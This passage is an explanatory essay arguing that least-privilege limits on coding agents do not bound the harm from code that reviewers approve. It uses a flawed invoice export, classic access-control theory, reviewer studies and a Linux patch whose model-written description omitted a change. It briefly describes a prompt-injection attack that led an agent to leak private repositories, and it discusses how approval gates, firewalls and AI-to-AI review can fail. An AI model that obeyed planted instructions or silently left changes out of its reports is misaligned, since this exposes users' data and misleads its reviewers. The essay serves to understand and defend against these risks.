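# Whether coding agents with least-privilege repository access can still cause harm through approved changes

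## How a coding agent's change gets from a task to production

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by reading files, running commands and editing code with little step-by-step direction. A person describes what they want, and the agent returns edits to the code. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts code for many software projects, sells one called Copilot cloud agent (Copilot coding agent until March 2026), and OpenAI's is called Codex.

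In a common arrangement, the agent has no direct access to the running product. The agent proposes a change, automated checks and a person review it, and a separate system then delivers it to users. How safe this is depends on what happens at each step.

### From task to production

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. A developer describes the feature in an issue, an entry on the project's list of bugs and requested features, and assigns it to the agent. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists several other ways to start the agent, including a chat prompt, a comment on an existing proposed code change, and an automation that starts it on a schedule or when a certain event occurs.

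The agent then needs the code in the repository, which holds the project's files and a record of changes to them. For each task, the Copilot agent gets a temporary computer in the cloud, where it can search the repository, edit files and run tests. It can change only the repository named in the task, and GitHub cuts off every session after 59 minutes. For the shop, the agent would probably look for the code that already shows orders on the screen and build on it. If producing a spreadsheet from scratch is tedious, the agent may add a dependency, which is outside code that a project uses, usually fetched as a package from a public registry.

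The agent saves its edits as commits, each a set of changes with a short message, on a branch. A branch is a separate line of work that doesn't affect the default branch, the version the team normally builds its product from. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), the agent also runs the project's own tests and some of GitHub's scans, and by default it tries to fix any problems they find before asking for a review.

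The next step is the pull request, a proposed change to a repository that others can review before anyone merges it. The main part of a pull request is the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The Copilot agent used to open a pull request for every task. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (March 2026) announced that the agent can now leave its work on the branch. The developer can then read the diff and ask the agent for corrections before deciding whether to open a pull request.

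A pull request normally starts the continuous integration (CI) pipeline, the automated steps that build and test a change and sometimes release it. On GitHub, teams write these steps as "workflows" for the GitHub Actions service. A pipeline might run the full test suite on a clean machine and start a static scanner, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. It might also check the project's dependencies against the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs.

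Meanwhile, a reviewer reads the diff for defects, which are errors that make the code behave differently than intended, and above all for vulnerabilities, which are defects that someone can exploit to breach security. For example, putting the columns of the shop's spreadsheet in the wrong order is a defect, while letting a customer download a stranger's orders by changing a number in the web address is also a vulnerability. The reviewer can approve the change or ask the agent to edit it again. Each repository has its own rule for how many approvals a pull request needs, and the number can be zero.

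Merging brings the branch's changes into the default branch. An approved change is one that passed whatever review and checks the repository required and was then merged. It may be a change that nobody read, if the repository requires no approvals.

Finally, the pipeline fetches the dependencies, builds the merged code into a runnable program, and deploys it to production, the machines that serve real customers. Some teams deploy every merge automatically. Others wait for a release date or use a staged rollout, in which a small share of users or machines gets the change first. The agent doesn't need to take part in any of this. Its session may have ended days earlier, but its code now runs under the shop's own accounts and can access the shop's order database.

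### The principle of least privilege

The reasoning behind such limits predates coding agents by half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting data in shared computers, lists eight design principles. Under the sixth, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

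Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege mainly limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege. Both benefits apply whether or not the program is hostile, and nobody has to know in advance how it will fail. If a reporting tool has no right to delete records, neither a bug in the tool nor an intruder who takes it over can delete them. This makes the principle a good fit for coding agents, whose mistakes are hard to predict.

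Two other principles on the list also apply to the path just described. "Fail-safe defaults" means that nobody has access by default and the designer has to justify each grant. "Separation of privilege", which the paper credits to a 1973 observation by R. Needham, means that a lock with two keys held by different people is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of a nuclear weapon. Code review by a second person follows the same pattern, with the author of a change holding one key and the reviewer the other.

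The 1975 glossary defines a permission as "a particular form of allowed access", such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. For a coding agent, a permission is an action that the access rules let it take directly, such as pushing (uploading) commits to one branch. The agent's authority is wider because it includes everything the agent can cause, including through people and programs that act on its output. Least privilege, as these systems apply it, restricts permissions.

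### What GitHub's agent may and may not do

The Copilot cloud agent is a useful example because GitHub publishes its limits in some detail. Only people with write access to a repository can set the agent to work on it, and comments from anyone else never reach it. Before passing an issue to the agent, GitHub removes hidden text, such as comments that a web page would not display. This is meant to hinder prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system will read.

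The agent can push to only one branch. This is usually a new branch created for the task, with a name beginning `copilot/`, but if someone calls the agent into an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. It cannot push to the default branch. The only Git commands it can run against the server are simple pushes (Git is the program that manages repositories). It cannot approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The repository's branch protections and required checks apply to the agent as they do to human developers, although an administrator can exempt it from a rule it cannot satisfy.

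When a developer asks the agent for a change, that developer's approval "won't count toward the required number", according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer has to approve the change before anyone can merge it. This prevents developers from meeting a requirement for a second person's review by approving work they requested. The same rule applies to automations, whose pull requests GitHub attributes to the person who set the automation up. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, so it doesn't ensure that a second person reads the change there.

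Pipelines often need secrets, meaning passwords and access tokens. According to GitHub, the agent cannot access the secrets that a team stores for ordinary GitHub Actions workflows, only those the team has set aside for agents. But if the agent could edit the code that a workflow runs, and the workflow then started automatically, the agent's code might gain access to the workflow's secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub therefore treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows wait until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

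A firewall, on by default, restricts the agent's internet access, mainly to stop code or other sensitive information from leaking. Its standard list of permitted addresses includes the package registries of a dozen programming languages, which the agent needs to build most projects. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning on the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command line, not the setup steps that a team has configured or the separate servers that supply the agent with extra tools. A sophisticated attack may get around it, and GitHub advises against treating it as "a comprehensive security solution".

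Several of these limits are defaults that an administrator can change. A repository administrator can let workflows start without the click, though GitHub warns that unreviewed code written by the agent may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Administrators can also turn off the built-in scans, add addresses to the firewall's list or switch the firewall off, unless the organisation has locked those settings. The limits on a team's Copilot agent therefore depend on how the repository and organisation are configured.

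Copilot code review, a separate product from the cloud agent, reads pull requests and comments on them. Its reviews do not ordinarily count as approvals, but in September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators count its approval toward the required number, for the whole repository or for chosen file paths (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default and in public preview. Like a person's approval, Copilot's lapses if anyone pushes new commits afterwards. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic AI reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the cloud agent. Together, the two announcements suggest that one AI system could write a change and another could approve it. GitHub's account of the cloud agent still calls for a human to review and merge its pull requests. But merging takes only a click, so a team that relies on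 the AI approval could merge a change whose diff no person had read.

### Approving an action and approving a change

The word "approve" covers two decisions. One is made during the work, when the agent has to ask to do something its permissions don't already allow. The other is made when the work is finished, and is about whether the code should become part of the product.

OpenAI's Codex shows how an agent's individual actions can be approved or refused. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can write to and whether it can use the network. It can act freely within those limits, but it must request approval to go beyond them, for instance to edit a file outside its permitted folders or contact a blocked address. The user rules on the request or, under the option described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second AI agent does. This agent's only job is to review such requests,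 and it receives a condensed record of the session and the exact action proposed. It is meant to block actions such as sending credentials to an untrusted destination or causing irreversible damage. The system halts Codex's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty requests.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, asks for permission before every action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how systems should decide what an agent may do, also argues for authorizing each action separately. Under this approach, the model only proposes a tool call, and something outside the model checks the call against what the human delegated, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. The paper adds that an agent with a properly verified identity can still misuse authority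 it validly holds if the delegation was too broad.

Even strict control over an agent's actions does little to catch bad code. In a sandbox like that of Codex, the agent can save a faulty line to a file in the project folder without asking anyone, because the edit crosses no boundary. OpenAI says that Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Copilot CLI would ask before making the edit, but the developer who approves it is judging one step of unfinished work, possibly before the code that would reveal the fault exists. The shop's developer could watch the agent all afternoon, refuse every dubious command, and still end up with a download page that gives customers access to strangers' orders.

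A reviewer who approves the diff has judged the resulting code, but may not know which commands the agent ran to produce it or what it tried to contact. To find out, the reviewer needs the session log, which GitHub links from each of the agent's commits.

GitHub shows two kinds of approval close together on the page. The "Approve and run workflows" button authorises the pipeline to execute the agent's code, while an approving review accepts the change. A developer who clicks the button to find out whether the tests pass has not agreed that the code is good. Even so, GitHub asks people to inspect the proposed changes before clicking, especially any edits to the workflow files.

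The National Research Council observed in *Computers at Risk* (1991) that technical measures may stop people from doing unauthorised things but cannot stop them from doing what their jobs entitle them to do. The same difficulty applies to a coding agent, whose job is to write code. Suppose a team uses the strictest settings. The agent pushes only to its one branch and reads no secrets, the firewall works, and the tests pass. A colleague who did not request the work reads the diff and approves it, and the change goes into production. What can still go wrong when all these limits hold?

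## Why limiting an agent's permissions does not limit what its code can do

Merged code has the permissions of the service that runs it, whoever wrote it. Limiting the agent's session does not change those permissions, so an agent that never had access to a customer's data can still write code that exposes it.

### An invoice export that checks the login but not the owner

Suppose the online shop has configured its agent as strictly as it can. The agent can push only to its own branch and has no database password. The team asks it to let customers export their invoices, and the agent writes an endpoint, which is a web address where the shop's program answers requests. Reduced to its essentials, the code looks like this:

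```
require_login(request)
invoice = database.find_invoice(request.invoice_number)
return as_spreadsheet(invoice)
```

The first line rejects requests from anyone who has not logged in. The next line fetches the invoice with the requested number, but the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer making the request. A correct version would search for an invoice with that number belonging to that customer, and return nothing if there were none.

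The agent's test logs in as a made-up customer, exports that customer's invoice and passes. A colleague reads the diff, doesn't notice that the code never checks who owns the invoice, and approves the change. The pipeline then deploys it to the shop's service, which can read the whole invoice table because it has to show every customer their own invoices. Any customer can now log in, change the number in the web address and download a stranger's invoice. If the shop numbers its invoices in sequence, a short script can collect all of them.

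The agent pushed to its branch, the colleague approved a pull request, the pipeline deployed merged code, and the service read invoices. Each had permission, so no access rule failed. The agent could not have queried the invoice table itself during its session because it lacked the password.

### Permission and authority

The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on access control. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro draw this distinction for programs, whose authority includes the effects they can cause through "permitted interactions with other programs". Mark Miller defined both terms informally in his doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), which deals with how separately written programs can damage one another when combined. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), using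 a small model of an object-oriented programming language.

In Miller and Shapiro's example, a program called Alice has permission to read the system file `/etc/passwd`, and a program called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it, although the access rules still give Bob no permission. This authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to communicate with Bob, and on Alice forwarding the text. An administrator who checked only the access rules would see the two permissions but not the forwarding.

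There are therefore two ways to estimate how far a program's authority extends. We can look only at permissions and assume that every program might do anything its permissions allow, which gives a safe but very wide limit. Or we can also look at what particular programs do, which gives a narrower one. For example, if Alice's code never forwards files, Bob cannot read this file through her. Miller and Shapiro object that formal security research had used only the wide limit for thirty years, and so had overlooked programs whose job is to enforce security.

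The narrower estimate is harder to make with a coding agent. The shop's service is in Alice's position, but the agent writes some of the service's code, so the service's past behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do after the next merge. Narrowing the limit requires knowing how the reviewers and automated checks behave, because they determine which of the agent's changes the service will run.

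Miller and Shapiro also found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and wrote that there is "an enormous difference between the two". They compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In contrast, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` receives two files already open and could work with access to nothing else. If `cat` were confined to those two files, a bug in it could damage only `bar.txt`, whereas a bug in `cp` could damage any of the user's files.

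Restricting a coding agent to one repository is like allowing `cat` to read only one file and write only to another, `bar.txt`. If the computer runs `bar.txt` as a script every night with administrator rights, `cat` could make the computer do anything an administrator can by writing the wrong text to that file. A repository whose contents go to production carries the same risk, except that reviewers and checks may reject a change before it runs.

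### The argument in symbols

The argument can be put more exactly with three sets:

- *P* is the set of actions that the agent may take directly.
- *S* is the set of permissions held by the service that runs merged code.
- *R* is the set of changes that the agent could propose and that the reviewers and checks would accept.

For a change *c* in *R*, let *E*(*c*, *S*) be the effects that *c* can have when a service with permissions *S* runs it. If we count an action as one of its own effects, the agent's authority *A* is:

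*A* = *P* ∪ ⋃<sub>*c* ∈ *R*</sub> *E*(*c*, *S*)

The agent can do whatever it is permitted to do directly, and it can also cause whatever any acceptable change would do in production. Least privilege makes *P* smaller, but *E*(*c*, *S*) depends only on the change and the service. As long as the agent can still propose changes, removing other actions from *P* does not remove the effects of accepted changes from *A*.

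In the shop, *P* contains reading the repository, editing files, running tests and pushing to one branch. *S* includes reading every invoice, and the faulty endpoint belongs to *R* because the colleague accepted it. Cutting off the agent's remaining internet access would make both *P* and *A* smaller, but "any customer can read any invoice" would still be in *A*. Removing the right to push would empty *R*, but the agent could then no longer deliver code.

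A smaller *P* can make *R* slightly smaller, because an agent that cannot read the company's internal documents may not know enough to write certain changes. But tight limits can also make mistakes harder to catch. An agent without realistic test data may submit a mistake that it would otherwise have found.

If reviewers accepted every change, *A* would include everything the service's permissions allow. If they caught every harmful change, *R* would contain only harmless ones. A team can therefore reduce *A* by reviewing and checking changes better, or by restricting the service's own permissions. The formula describes what an agent could cause, by mistake or on purpose, but not how likely it is to do so. It also treats *S* as fixed, although a change to the permission settings could enlarge it.

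### The confused deputy

The flaw in the invoice endpoint closely resembles one that Norm Hardy described in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* tells his "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. So that it could save these statistics, the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

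One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler open it and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence for its home directory, and could not specify which to use. The invoice endpoint has the same problem. A customer supplies an invoice number, and the service looks it up using the shop's right to read every invoice, when it should use only the customer's right to read their own. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant access to it. To direct the compiler to the billing file, the user would then have had to supply a right to access it, not just its name. Similarly, the shop could give the export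 code access to only the logged-in customer's invoices.

Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody later added the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. So whether code is safe can depend on permissions that are set somewhere else. The three lines of the invoice export would do no harm in a service that could read only one customer's records, and a diff normally doesn't show which records a service can read.

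The confused deputy explains how the customer gets the invoice, but it describes the agent's role less well. Nobody tricked the service into running the agent's code, since the team installed it deliberately. The Trojan horse, which Hardy calls a "companion problem", is a closer match. On a system like Tymshare's, a program runs with the authority of the person who runs it, and a hostile program can abuse that authority. The agent's code likewise runs with the authority of the shop's service, although the code is wrong rather than hostile.

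### Who may influence trusted code

Much early computer security research was about keeping classified information from people without clearance. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for a US Air Force project, deals instead with sabotage, meaning the improper modification of data and programs. Biba separates direct threats from indirect ones, which he compares to attacking a person with a knife and poisoning their food. In a computer, a direct attack overwrites another program's data, while an indirect one supplies that program with a subroutine that misbehaves.

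Biba treats executing a program as a way of reading it, because the computer takes its instructions from what it reads. In his example, a military logistics program calls a shared routine to find the best route. Everyone may need to use the routine, but it must be protected against tampering at least as well as the most critical program that calls it.

One of his policies, the low-water mark, gives every program and every file an integrity level. When a program *s* reads a file *o*, its level il(*s*) drops to the lower of the two:

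il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*))

The program may then modify only files at or below its new level. Biba proves that under these rules information can never pass from one file to another with a higher level, no matter how many programs handle it.

If the shop applied this policy and gave the agent's branch a low level, a service that ran the agent's code would drop to that level and could no longer change invoices. This would block an endpoint that let customers alter one another's invoices, but not the invoice export, which only reads invoices. The shop would therefore need a separate rule against disclosure.

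The policy is also impractical, and Biba concedes that it has "rather disagreeable behavior". Levels never rise, so a program can lose access to files it needs and can regain it only by restarting. In practice, a software team lets reviewers raise the level of the code. The agent's branch is an untrusted proposal until they approve it, and once merged, the same text becomes part of the service.

Biba does not explain how to make that decision well. He assumes that someone outside the system has already established that each program behaves properly, and his model then protects the program from later tampering. A component that is "malicious or, more likely, incorrect" poses an internal threat, which Biba leaves to program verification because access control generally cannot deal with it. The flaw in the invoice export is an internal threat once the shop has merged the code.

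Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's report, contrasts secrecy with integrity. A program must read a secret to leak it, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. Integrity therefore requires some trust in whoever does the writing. Even if the shop could prove from its logs that the agent never saw an invoice, it would not know whether the agent's code was any good.

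David Clark and David Wilson made a similar division for commercial systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, people may change protected data only by running particular programs, and someone must first certify that those programs keep the data valid. The computer can enforce the list of who may run which program on which data, but certification takes human judgement, and the model bars those who certify a program from running it. Clark and Wilson were concerned with fraud and error in records, not with leaks, but the division also applies to the shop. Its access rules ensured that only merged code could reach the invoices, but could not ensure that the merged code was correct.

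### What least privilege does prevent

Many serious harms lie in *P*, and removing an action from *P* prevents the agent from taking it directly. The shop's agent cannot connect to the database and delete the invoice table. It cannot send the payment provider's password to a stranger, because it does not have the password. It also cannot release code before the required reviews and checks. The benefit of review depends on the agent being unable to merge its own work, because otherwise *R* would include every change it could write.

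*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of the damage that broad permissions can do. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers every repository the user can reach. The assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. According to the paper, a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this.

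They also cite evidence that excess permissions are common. One analysis found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. In another study, with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. Asking a person for permission each time may not help much, since one vendor reported that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts.

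Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research. The list also includes validated deployment, monitoring during operation and human oversight as separate principles, so least privilege does not have to manage these risks alone.

### Least privilege for agents in 2026

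Several papers from 2026 try to fit permissions more closely to what an agent is doing. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system in which a small language model, trained for the purpose, reads each task's description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires. The test uses 600 office tasks invented for a fictional company with six departments. Noyan weights each permission by its risk, from 1 to 3, and measures how much of the total weight each safeguard removes from an agent that would otherwise hold all 15. A fixed limit for each department removes 27.9%, and adding the model's predictions raises this to 84.4%.

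The figure includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. At the recommended setting, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, while Noyan's own standard for practical use allowed less than 10%. The larger problem for the shop is that the measure counts only permissions. The shop's agent never had a database credential, so removing credentials could not have prevented the invoice leak. Noyan's argument that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have is correct only for direct use.

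Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily get more. Each extra permission carries a penalty that the agent's planning component can see. The penalty depends on the kind of operation, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also rises as the agent comes closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. The penalty goes up by half if the agent has one of the three and triples if it has two, and the system refuses to grant the third. The paper describes the design but does not settle how well it works in practice.

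Their definition of "effective authority" is close to Miller's. It covers every operation that the agent can cause the deployed system to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. In practice, though, their system adds up only the permissions that the agent currently holds. If those permissions are the same, writing to a repository counts the same whether the agent corrects a spelling mistake or adds an endpoint that exposes every invoice. When the loaned permission expires, the agent can no longer write to the repository, but the endpoint stays in production.

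Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, goes furthest beyond direct permissions, arguing that an agent's permissions should be assessed together with those of the agents it can influence. Parisel represents a company's agents as points in a graph. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can communicate. To keep the graph manageable, Parisel includes the arrow only if the resources involved are sensitive enough and far enough apart in the company's structure. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

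This has nearly the same form as the formula for *A*, but the points in Parisel's graph are agents. The shop's invoice service is an ordinary program, so the graph would include neither the service nor the effects of the code it runs. A security team could add the service as if it were an agent. The coding agent writes to the repository and the service reads from it, so an arrow could join them, and the service's right to read every invoice would then count towards the coding agent's autonomy.

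That would be a useful but coarse warning, because Parisel's calculation would treat the coding agent as having all of the service's permissions, as if reviewers accepted every change. It would give the same result for a team with careful reviewers as for one that approves everything. The theory can identify an agent that influences another agent whose approval it needs, which would matter where one AI system reviews another's code. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company and reports no trial in a real one. All three papers deal with what agents may do and whom they may influence, and none models which changes a reviewer would accept or what those changes would do in production.

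### Two objections

One could object that the reviewer, not the agent, is responsible for the harm because the reviewer approved the invoice export. GitHub divides responsibility in a somewhat similar way. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch*, an interviewer asks who is responsible when an AI-written fix closes one security flaw and opens another. Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president of product management at GitHub, replies that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that customers decide what to merge.

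This may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not settle what caused the leak. The leak would not have happened if the agent had written the ownership check or if the colleague had rejected the change, so both caused it, whichever one the company holds responsible. In his 1988 article, Hardy described the loss of the billing file, then asked separately who was to blame and what the company could change, and spent most of the article on the second question. Accountability may still make *R* smaller, since reviewers who expect to answer for a leak may read more carefully. A company would have to measure how much more carefully they read.

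The other objection, that all of this applies equally to human programmers, is correct. A new employee who could only push to a branch could have written the same three lines, and nothing in the formula is specific to AI. Biba and Hardy were writing about ordinary programs decades before coding agents existed. If agents require extra caution, the reason must be how they work or how people use them.

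Outsiders may find it easier to influence an agent than a human programmer. People can be deceived too, but a programmer doesn't usually obey instructions hidden in a bug report. Parkinson and colleagues treat the model, and everything it reads, as potentially hostile. In Biba's terms, the people who can influence the shop's code may then include anyone whose text reaches the agent.

Help Net Security's interviewer also raises the possibility of an agent opening 2,000 pull requests overnight, which would leave review as the bottleneck. Oliveira answers that GitHub's product groups the fixes and lets the customer set the pace, and he advises security chiefs against merely turning a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. He adds that GitHub's fixing agent reruns the security scans and the project's tests on its own work, a step that a hurried programmer might skip.

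For the invoice export, the most important difference between a programmer's change and an agent's is probably how many people have thought about the code. A programmer and a reviewer both have a chance to ask whose invoices the endpoint returns, but when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who reads it before customers start using it.

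## What human reviewers miss, and how many agent changes they read

A reviewer can stop a harmful change only by opening the diff and noticing what is wrong with it. Researchers have studied what reviewers notice by planting flaws in code and asking developers to review it. They have also counted the reviews on many thousands of real pull requests, including those written by agents, to learn how many changes anyone opens.

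### What a diff shows and hides

A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines on either side. This makes it fairly easy to spot a line that is wrong in itself, such as one that adds a discount to the price instead of subtracting it. A missing line is harder to spot, because nothing on the screen indicates that, for example, the shop's invoice export needs an ownership check.

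A line's correctness can also depend on a rule in another file. Suppose the shop has a shared function that returns only the logged-in customer's invoices, and the colleague who wrote it left a comment above it asking programmers to use it everywhere. The diff shows the agent's direct call to the database, but not the function or the comment. That colleague would probably object, but a reviewer from another team might not know that either exists.

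Duplicated code is hard to see in review because the original is elsewhere in the repository. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), a comparison of pull requests by agents and by people, found that agents add significantly more redundant code. It suggests that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it repeats logic already in the project. A duplicate may be harmless when it is merged, but if the agent copies a permission check and somebody later corrects only the original, the copy will keep applying the old rule.

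Reviewers can also tell little from a diff about how the code will behave under load. An export that sends the database one query per invoice runs quickly in a test with three invoices. For a wholesale customer with 40,000 invoices, it would send 40,000 queries, which could slow the shop down for everyone. To foresee this, the reviewer has to know how much data the production system holds.

Deletions are easy to overlook in a large diff. If an agent reorganises a 300-line file, the diff may show hundreds of removed lines, most of which reappear further down. One that doesn't reappear might be the line that limits how often someone can guess a password. To notice this, the reviewer would have to match each removed line with its new position. The tests may still pass, because a login test usually logs in only once.

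Reviewers can overcome all of these limits by opening the other files, running the code or asking the author why a line was removed. That takes time, and they must first have some reason to suspect a problem.

### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change to a Java program online. The change was about 140 lines long and dealt with employees' vacations. The researchers did not tell the reviewers beforehand that the study was about security.

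Eighty of the participants got a version with an SQL injection flaw, in which the program inserts a user's text directly into a database query, so the user can add their own commands. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and the diff contained everything a reviewer needed to find either one.

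The SQL injection was much easier to find. In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) reported it, but only 14 of 66 (21%) reported the missing range check. The researchers attribute this to SQL injection's well-known pattern, which textbooks teach and many participants had met at work. A missing range check has no such pattern, so reviewers have to work out the attack themselves. The missing ownership check in the invoice export is probably more like the missing range check, because the code doesn't match a textbook pattern.

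The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of the remaining 28 participants found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing range check. Of the 66 participants whose code had the range flaw, 45 never found it. Eight participants said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the code for the vulnerability.

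A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether better instructions would help. It gave 150 participants a change with two flaws. One put sensitive information into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. The researchers told everyone to assume the code compiled and passed its tests, which is also what a reviewer sees when an agent's pull request has cleared the pipeline.

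Of the 33 participants who got no further instructions, one (3%) found the error message and seven (21%) found the MD5 flaw. The researchers asked the other 117 to look for security problems, and 46% of them found the error message and 62% found the MD5 flaw. Some of the 117 also got a security checklist, in one version cut down to seven items that applied to this change, but the checklists made no significant difference.

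The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Several who had not received it said they had focused on other things, such as readability. Three said finding the MD5 flaw was not their job, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". The only uninstructed participant who found the error-message leak worked at a bank that warns its staff about that kind of leak.

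Asking reviewers to look for security problems takes almost no effort, so a team that doesn't already do it should probably start. But more than half of the participants still missed the error message after being asked. It is also unclear how long the effect would last if the same instruction appeared on every pull request.

A team could instead add reviewers. If each one had a 21% chance of finding a flaw like the missing range check, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of *k* reviewers would find it is:

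1 − (1 − 0.21)<sup>*k*</sup>

If reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one finds a vulnerability is about 38% with two reviewers and 51% with three, and it takes ten to reach 90%. The true figures would probably be lower, because reviewers on the same team tend to know, and overlook, the same things. Braz and colleagues report that Edmundson and colleagues, who studied security reviews of web applications, warned that manual review could be impractical because finding one vulnerability may take several reviewers.

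These detection rates may not carry over to a real team. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, whereas a real reviewer may know the system well, will have to deal with the consequences, and has other work waiting. Both experiments predate today's coding agents, and neither told participants that an AI system had written the code. Being told this might have made them more careful.

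Code review is still useful when detection rates are low. In their survey of earlier research, Braz and colleagues cite Thompson and Wagner's study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Reviewers who catch one in five flaws of a certain kind reduce the number a team releases, though the team still releases the other four.

### The Linux 6.15 patch

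*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a patch (a proposed change) that the Linux developer Sasha Levin discussed at a conference in June 2025. The patch had gone into version 6.15 of the Linux kernel under Levin's name. A language model had written all of it, including the description, and Levin had reviewed and tested it. He presented it as the sort of small, well-defined task that these models do well. The patch converted a hash table, a structure for looking items up quickly, from one programming interface to another. The old interface took the table's size, 128, and the new one took the exponent, 7, since 128 is 2 to the 7th power. The model converted the value correctly and also removed an operation that the new interface made unnecessary.

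The patch also removed the table's `__read_mostly` marker, which makes the compiler store the table with other data that the kernel often reads but rarely changes, so that the processor can reach it faster. The maintainer who accepted the patch did not notice the removal.

The maintainer, who posts as nevets on the Linux news site LWN, wrote in a comment there that he missed the removal "because I thought Sasha had written it", and that Levin would not have dropped the marker without mentioning it (nevets, 2025, *ReviewGPT*). At first he thought the removal was a bug, since the table hardly changes after the system starts. He then decided the marker could probably go, because the table is used only for trace output, where speed is not critical. He still thought the removal should have been a separate patch.

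Neither the maintainer nor Corbet reports a crash, a slowdown or a security problem, so the case is not an example of serious harm. It is useful because the maintainer explains what he relied on. He knew how Levin worked, and took Levin's silence about the marker as a sign that nothing had happened to it. This is a sensible way to review a careful colleague's work. But an omission from a language model's description may not reflect any judgment about what was omitted, and the maintainer didn't know that a model had written this one.

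LWN's readers disagreed about whether the maintainer should have been told that a model wrote the patch. In the comments on Corbet's article, drago01 argued that only a patch's correctness matters, and that reviews exist to check it. excors replied that reviewers learn from experience which errors well-meaning people make, and that models make different ones. The maintainer's account supports excors, because his judgement of whether the patch was correct depended partly on who he thought had written it.

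Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that kernel developers then debated how to disclose such patches. David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag naming the tool, while Levin preferred to list the model as a co-developer. Steve Rostedt thought tags could help find patterns in the bugs a particular tool introduces. Mark Brown worried that some people would use the tools without disclosing it, whatever the rules were. Levin pointed out that people send the patches, and held that whoever sends one is responsible for its contents.

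Disclosure is less of a problem with an agent like Copilot's, which opens pull requests under its own name, so reviewers can see that no trusted colleague wrote the code. The evidence is mixed on whether they then read it more carefully.

### How much scrutiny agents' pull requests receive

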